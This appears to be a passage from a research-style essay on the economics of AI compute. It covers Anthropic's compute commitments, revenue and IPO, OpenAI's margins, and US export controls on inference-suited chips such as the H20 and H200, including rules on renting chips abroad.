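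Birch is still vulnerable to a price war on the hard questions. Once Alder has spent its billion on training, it gains from any sale above 1 cent, so it can undercut Birch, which loses money on any sale below 8.5 cents. Birch is safest in a market too small to justify Alder's training run, or when Alder doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone. But a chip shortage would be a problem for Birch too, because its long answers need 8.5 times as much computing capacity as Alder's. So there may be more room for smaller companies, as Ord suggests, but probably more in specialised work than in mass-market assistants.

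### Booking capacity before the customers arrive

Birch's $100 million does not include the chips that will serve its customers, and someone has to order those long before the customers arrive. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as writing that it pays its compute expenses "as compute becomes available to us", by which time it can use the chips to earn money. Anthropic therefore doesn't need the full price of a contract in cash when it signs. But it has to commit revenue it doesn't yet have, and many of the contracts require payment even if the chips sit idle.

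Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold in a year when it had planned for tenfold. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion a year, expects tenfold annual growth, and books compute 15 months ahead to cost half of its expected revenue. It expects revenue to reach a rate of $178 billion a year by then, so it books $89 billion a year of compute. If revenue grows only fivefold a year, it reaches a rate of $75 billion a year, which is less than the compute bill.

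Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments to it than it has made to its suppliers. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. At the end of September, it had $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months (*Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, CNN Chile, 2026).

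That $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. In that quarter Anthropic spent about 58% of its revenue on compute. To keep the share at 58% while paying these commitments, it would need about $120 billion of revenue over the 12 months, so revenue would have to grow roughly 24% a quarter. That is quite possible, since revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, but at 24% growth the commitments would use up the whole 58% and leave nothing for additional short-term compute.

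### Why the tallies of Anthropic's commitments differ

Anthropic's October prospectus left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts listed there:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to 2033 | No |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | No |
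| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | No |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | Only in limited cases |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | Partly |
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion, five-year leases | No |
| Google and other providers, later capacity | $125–150 billion, estimated | Not stated |
| AMD | Over $20 billion, expected | No |

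("No" means only if the supplier breaks the contract or, for Broadcom, defaults. Microsoft's contract also lets Anthropic drop capacity that never arrives.)

Most of the published totals are sums of different rows:

- The first six rows, which are contracts for cloud computing, add up to $476 billion. Kahn gives at least $475 billion for cloud compute, and up to $750 billion with leases.
- With Broadcom's leases, the sum is $637 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in seven contracts and says Anthropic can't cancel 70% of it, or $441 billion.
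- All nine rows come to between $782 billion and $807 billion. The New York Times tally that Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report is the upper figure.

Bloomberg's count of $417 billion, which Hindustan Times cites, is lower because it covers only commitments made since the end of 2025. The narrowest measure, minimum purchase commitments, excludes leases and was about $314 billion in the November filing.

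Anthropic then published its own total of $895.4 billion. This is higher than any press tally, even though it excludes the last two rows, which have no fixed dollar amounts. It therefore includes more than $250 billion beyond the seven contracts that Tully counted. Google's commitment had risen to about $121 billion, but most of the difference must come from new agreements or ones that Anthropic hadn't described in October. About half of the total is due before the end of 2030.

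Anthropic's actual spending may differ from these figures. Some final costs depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver (The Indian Express, 2026). The SpaceXAI contract is the largest source of uncertainty because Anthropic could end it at 90 days' notice. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is more than a third of the average annual cost of the five largest contracts with stated amounts, which Tom's Hardware puts at $103 billion. The $900 billion total therefore overstates how firmly Anthropic is committed, at least for the next few years.

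### How well usage pays

So far Anthropic's sales have more than kept up with its compute bill. Its revenue for each dollar spent on compute, including research, was:

| Quarter | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.40 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Just under $0.70 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About $1.72 |

The last figure follows from revenue of $16.96 billion and a compute bill of about $9.86 billion. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, after losing $1.7 billion in the first. It lost $567 million in the third quarter, but Nolan reports that the loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion.

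The cash figures support the usage argument even more strongly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion from its operations and invested $482 million in equipment. It had raised $141.1 billion in capital since its founding, and at the end of September it still had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz concludes that it has spent very little money, which seems right, because its customers have paid for most of what it has done.

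But the rise to $2.08 was partly luck, because Anthropic had greatly underestimated demand. It had booked its long-term capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, so revenue rose with demand while the cost of those chips stayed the same. The ratio won't reliably stay around two. It would fall if demand came in below the forecast, and it already fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute to catch up with demand.

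OpenAI's figures for 2025 are much weaker. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, studied the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. They counted all of OpenAI's products, because the company doesn't report revenue by model:

| Item, August to December 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Compute for serving | $4 billion |
| Staff who don't work on research | $1 billion |
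| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2 billion |

The gross profit, revenue minus the cost of compute for serving, was about $2 billion. The other costs used up nearly all of it, even before OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. In the four months before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. GPT-5 had four months to earn this back, but at a gross profit of $0.5 billion a month it would have needed ten.

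Sevilla and colleagues admit that their choice of four months is arbitrary. One could add the work on o1 and o3, which GPT-5 built on, or subtract work that will also benefit later models. Their main point holds either way. A model loses value quickly once a competitor releases a better one, so a good margin on each answer may not last long enough to pay for the training.

In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and a gross margin of about 33%, which left about $4.3 billion towards an estimated $15 billion of research and development. OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, so the gap of nearly $11 billion isn't the same as cash burn. Even if the research figure included all $6 billion of the shares it awarded that year, almost $5 billion would have had to come from investors, before any other costs. At the 2025 margin, covering the projected $19 billion of research compute for 2026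 would take about $58 billion of revenue, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, and about $4 billion of that went to users of the free version, who pay nothing. If their answers get longer, OpenAI spends more and earns nothing extra, except from the ads it has begun to show some of them. The problem is milder with subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly fee. The customers who buy test-time compute as they use it are mainly businesses that pay by the token, which explains part of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

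### Customers, investors and cloud companies

Revenue from usage can cover the compute for serving because customers pay for the tokens. Nobody buys RL rollouts, so the developer has to pay for all of them, including failed ones, before it has a better model to sell. If Alder replaced its $1 billion pretraining run with $100 million of pretraining and $900 million of RL, it would still need $1 billion in advance.

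This hardly mattered while RL cost little, but Ord points out that once RL costs as much as pretraining, a further tenfold increase becomes a major expense. The shift from pretraining to RL therefore doesn't reduce the need for capital, and only the shift towards longer reasoning for paying customers can.

A developer with a successful model can use the profits from it to fund the next one. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66% of its revenue, or $10.8 billion, after the costs of serving, partner fees and marketing. It used at least $5.9 billion of compute on research and internal work. Salaries, staff shares and other costs more than used up the rest, but customers of the existing models were clearly paying for a large part of the rollouts and experiments. A company that has no popular model yet needs investors instead, which makes it harder for new competitors to enter if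 RL keeps growing.

Cloud companies and lenders pay for most of the equipment. Chips and other hardware make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. In an ordinary cloud contract, the cloud company buys all the hardware and recovers the money through rent. In some newer deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first such deal, Big Sky, raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus.

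Anthropic is starting to procure chips itself and install them in rented data centres, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. This should be cheaper than short-term compute, but *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (Hindustan Times, 2026) predicts that the programme will absorb much of the cash the company would otherwise generate. If so, Anthropic will need more capital in advance as it tries to lower the cost of serving customers.

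Anthropic's share sale in November suggests that it agrees. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a small part of it for the founders, and suppliers and partners including Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft bought another $26 billion of shares privately (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026)). Anthropic already had $132 billion and positive cash flow, so it didn't need this money to pay its current bills. It listed compute and infrastructure among the intended uses. The money also makes its promises more credible, since a supplier is unlikely to build data centres for a customer that couldn't survive one bad year.

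If demand falls short, the contracts determine who loses money first. SpaceXAI would be left with unused chips 90 days after Anthropic gave notice, while Anthropic would have to keep paying Google, Amazon and Microsoft from its reserves. If the reserves ran out, the suppliers would bear further losses, and Broadcom would have to honour its guarantees to lenders. The chips' owners could rent them to someone else, but probably at a low price, because a slump bad enough to ruin Anthropic would likely hurt other AI companies too.

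Amazon and Google are the most exposed to a slump. After the share sale they own 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic, and they rent it chips and sell its models through their clouds. They could lose rent, sales commissions and much of the value of their shares at the same time.

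## Export controls on chips suited to inference

The United States restricts which AI chips companies may sell to Chinese developers, so those developers can't solve a chip shortage just by buying more. When the restrictions began in October 2022, pretraining was the main way to improve a model, and officials judged chips mostly by how fast they did arithmetic. Generating tokens depends more on memory speed. Nvidia could therefore design the H20, which has slow arithmetic but fast memory, and sell it legally in China.

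### What the rules measure

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of export controls, at first required a licence to export a chip to China if it exceeded a limit on arithmetic speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links to other chips.

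A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these tests. The new main measure was total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Another measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the changes were meant to counter buyers who used several smaller chips in place of one restricted chip.

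Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes two tiers, one for the most powerful data-centre chips and one for weaker chips that could still train large models. Taking the tiers together, the rule covered any data-centre chip with:

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

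The H20 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 and a die area of 814 mm², which gives a performance density of 2.9. These figures put it just outside the rule, whose limits did not cover memory.

### H20, H100 and H200

These are Nvidia's specifications for the three chips:

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP per second) | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
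| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| 8-bit FLOP per byte fetched | 74 | 591 | 412 |

The H100 and H200 are 6.7 times as fast as the H20 for training, but Patel and Kourabi write that the H20 beats the H100 for decode. If the chips spend all their time reading weights, the H20 is about 1.2 times as fast as the H100, because its memory bandwidth is 4.0 TB/s and the H100's is 3.35 TB/s.

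Long rollouts are more complicated. Suppose Kimi K2.6 writes 32,000 tokens per rollout on an eight-chip server with full memory. Each token needs about 215 billion FLOP, including roughly 150 billion for attention, and these chips do that arithmetic at 8 bits.

| Server with eight chips | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that fit beside the weights | 450 | 235 | 1,055 |
| Tokens per second at peak speeds | 11,000 | 9,800 | 36,000 |
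| Tokens per second at real-world speeds | 5,300 | 2,800 | 10,300 |

The last row is only a rough guide because it uses Epoch AI's corrections, which come from newer chips. The H20's lead over the H100 here comes more from the size of its memory than from its speed. Once the weights are loaded, the H20 server has almost twice as much room left for caches as the H100 server.

At peak speeds, the H20 server becomes compute-bound at about 220 rollouts, half the number that fit in its memory, because Kimi's compressed cache takes few bytes to read but a lot of arithmetic to use. The whole calculation needs around 360 FLOP per byte read, and the H20 can do only 74 in the time it takes to read a byte. If a lab could spread one copy of the weights over many servers without losing speed, the H100 would generate roughly two to four times as many tokens as the H20. The H20 is therefore better than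 the H100 for decode on small installations, or for models with large uncompressed caches, but not in general. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek both compress their caches, which makes the H20's slow arithmetic more of a handicap for them.

The H200 is at least as good as the other two chips at everything, so selling it to China is a much bigger concession than selling the H20.

### From the H20 to the H200

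In December 2024 the agency added HBM to the controls, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024) describes. The new rule covered stacks with more than 2 GB per second of bandwidth per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production. It applied to memory sold separately, so Chinese chip designers lost their foreign suppliers of HBM. It did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, and Chinese buyers could still get 96 GB of HBM in every H20.

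In April 2025, the US government began treating memory as a reason to control a whole chip. It told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and few companies bought it.

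Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the government taking 25% (Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026)). In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

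So the published rules now limit bandwidth as well as arithmetic, but at generous levels. The new bandwidth limit is 1.6 times the H20's bandwidth, and the new TPP limit is almost nine times the 2,400 that the H20 was built to stay under. Sellers also have to meet conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received.
- Exports can't delay orders from American customers.
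- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips.
- The buyer has to screen remote users, and the seller has to list those from China and several other countries.

### Licences without deliveries

Most of the approved chips didn't reach China in the first half of 2026, largely because Beijing discouraged purchases. Deccan Chronicle cites a January report that Chinese officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. By May, the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that none had arrived and that the companies had pulled back from buying after guidance from their government. Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips have to pass through the United States for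 the US government to collect its 25%.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, called H200 exports "minimal". Li (2026) describes them the same way in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 each, that is 96,000 chips. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and an estimated 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Those 600,000 would be worth $15 billion at the same price, so most of them can't be part of the $2.4 billion. Nvidia may have booked those sales in other quarters or not yet booked them, or the estimate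 may be too high.

On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already been refusing most deliveries (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). On 19 November a House committee released records of licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, granted between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

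If all 879,000 chips were H200s, they would have about 60% of Colossus 2's arithmetic capacity. So American policy was far more permissive than the delivery figures suggest, and the main obstacle to large imports was on the Chinese side.

### The argument for limiting bandwidth

One argument for controlling chips like the H20 is that reasoning models let a country with more inference capacity get more out of the same model. RL makes these chips useful for training too, because a chip that is too slow for pretraining can still generate rollouts that help improve a model.

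An H20 used only to serve customers can still help research by freeing a better chip for it. Patel and Kourabi report that DeepSeek, short of compute in 2025, served users at only about 20 tokens per second, which let it batch many requests together and keep as much compute as possible for its own work. With a supply of H20s for customers, DeepSeek would have had less need to choose between faster service and research.

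The other part of the argument is that controls are most effective on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China has its own processors but very little HBM. Finished foreign chips contain HBM, so selling H200s to China partly undoes the ban on selling HBM there.

American officials now accept much of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on rented chips, justifies its limits by citing the danger of "training or running" advanced models, and mentions cyber-espionage and weapons development. But it measures computing power only by arithmetic performance.

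### The argument for selling

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that AI systems around the world should be built on American technology. Developers write and tune their software for the chips they have. If Chinese developers have only Huawei's chips, their software will make those chips easier for everyone else to use, and buying them will give Huawei revenue to improve them. Kessler made a similar case in January, saying that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

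Some also argue that controls speed up China's own chip industry by giving it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Patel and Kourabi report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the main buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips, are giving extensive feedback on the next version.

The events of 2026 cast doubt on both claims. The United States offered the H200, but Beijing told companies to hold back and buy Chinese chips. Sales can't keep developers on American technology if their own government stops them from buying. By cutting off supplies, the controls of 2022 and 2023 may still have made Beijing more determined to replace Nvidia. But Beijing's response suggests that reversing the controls now brings less benefit than Huang hoped.

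The technical objection is that rollouts are only part of the work. Someone still has to pretrain the model and run the trainer, and slow arithmetic hurts both. Suppose an H20 generates rollouts 1.2 times as fast as an H100 and trains 6.7 times as slowly. Then it takes this many H20s to replace 100 H100s:

| Rollouts' share of the H100s' time | H20s needed |
|---|---|
| None (pretraining) | 670 |
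| 50% | 375 |
| 73% | 240 |
| 90% | 140 |

The objection is right about a lab that has only H20s, but a lab with some better chips can avoid most of the penalty. If rollouts take 73% of the compute time, 61 H20s for rollouts and 27 H100s for training do the same work as 100 H100s. To prevent this, controls on arithmetic performance would have to keep even that small number of fast chips out of China, and they haven't. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that a data centre China Telecom was using had Nvidia's B300, which is far above any legal limit.

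The need for pretraining is still the better reason to think that selling China only H20s would hold it back. Open models weaken even this reason, because a developer can start RL from a model that someone else has pretrained, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

### What China can make itself

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand took most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Z.ai, by contrast, used hardly any of its compute to serve customers in early 2025.

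Chinese chips had filled only part of the gap by mid-2025. DeepSeek still served its models only on Nvidia chips because they performed better, but Patel and Kourabi expected it to start using Huawei's. They estimated that SMIC, China's leading processor manufacturer, would make enough silicon for 380,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2025 and several million in 2026. Huawei had also got around the controls to obtain 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies per chip.

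Each 910C also needs eight stacks of HBM, so 1.45 million of them need 11.6 million stacks. Huawei could draw on stacks that Chinese companies had bought before the December 2024 ban, but once those run out it depends on Chinese suppliers. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, might produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for about 250,000 chips, however many processors SMIC makes. The forecast may have been optimistic, since Tom's Hardware found in 2026 that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

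The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have a combined bandwidth of about 2.9 million TB per second. A year's output of 250,000 910Cs, at 3.2 TB per second each, would have 0.8 million. Admitting the H200s would therefore add more capacity for generating tokens than three years of domestic production at that rate. Beijing's refusal gives up that capacity, and the comparison is the best evidence that limits on HBM and bandwidth restrict China more than limits on processors do.

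Huawei is trying to get around this limit by developing its own memory. In September 2025 it announced two versions of its next chip, one with 1.6 TB per second of memory bandwidth for prefill and one with 4 TB per second for decode and training. The second version would match the H20's bandwidth and do arithmetic much faster. Huawei planned to release it at the end of 2026, but the number it can make can't be determined from the specifications.

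### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could usually rent one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had once advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to China (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company with chips in Malaysia. American officials also suspect it of sending Nvidia chips to China (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

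In May 2026 officials confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries also need licences to buy advanced chips, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces to 2023. Under the rule on rented chips, which took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips.

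The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so many of these arrangements could still be running legally in December 2026.

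Congress may go further. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China. WilmerHale points out that the agency had supported the Act, apparently because officials thought they needed a new law before they could regulate remote access. A company that challenges the new rule in court could cite that support to argue that the agency lacks authority under existing law.

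### Rollouts below the limit

A limit of 750 chips is low for pretraining, but it restricts rollouts much less. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H200s would need almost four years to pretrain Llama 3.1. Based on the real-world figures above, the same chips running Kimi would generate about a million tokens per second, or 2.6 million rollouts of 32,000 tokens a day. That is enough for more than 600 training steps a day at the 4,096 rollouts per step used for INTELLECT-2. Agent tasks with hundreds of thousands of tokens would allow far fewer rollouts, but a developer could also rent chips at several sites.

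RL suits that approach because rollout sites need little communication. A developer could keep the trainer in China and rent a few hundred chips from each of ten operators. The new rule partly addresses this by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Ten sites that hold the same weights and work through the same list of tasks arguably fit that description. But the developer's software links them, and each operator may know only about its own chips. Morrison Foerster calls the method of adding up capacity a key issue for companies to raise with the agency.

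Using very small sites could bring the developer under an older control. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that, in the agency's view, this control already applies when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's capacity. To avoid both rules, the developer would have to use no more than half of the capacity at every site, which makes large data centres with many other customers more useful to it than small ones.

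The rule also exempts chips used only for recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social network. A company could rent thousands of chips for recommendations and break the rule by generating rollouts on them when demand is low, and an operator might find this hard to notice.

The trainer would still need fast arithmetic. To learn once from each of those 2.6 million daily rollouts, it would need about 470 H100s, or more than 3,000 H20s, not counting the arithmetic for attention. Large Chinese internet companies, with around 10,000 H200s each, have enough. A smaller developer might not, and renting the trainer abroad as well would use up much of the 12 million TPP at one site.
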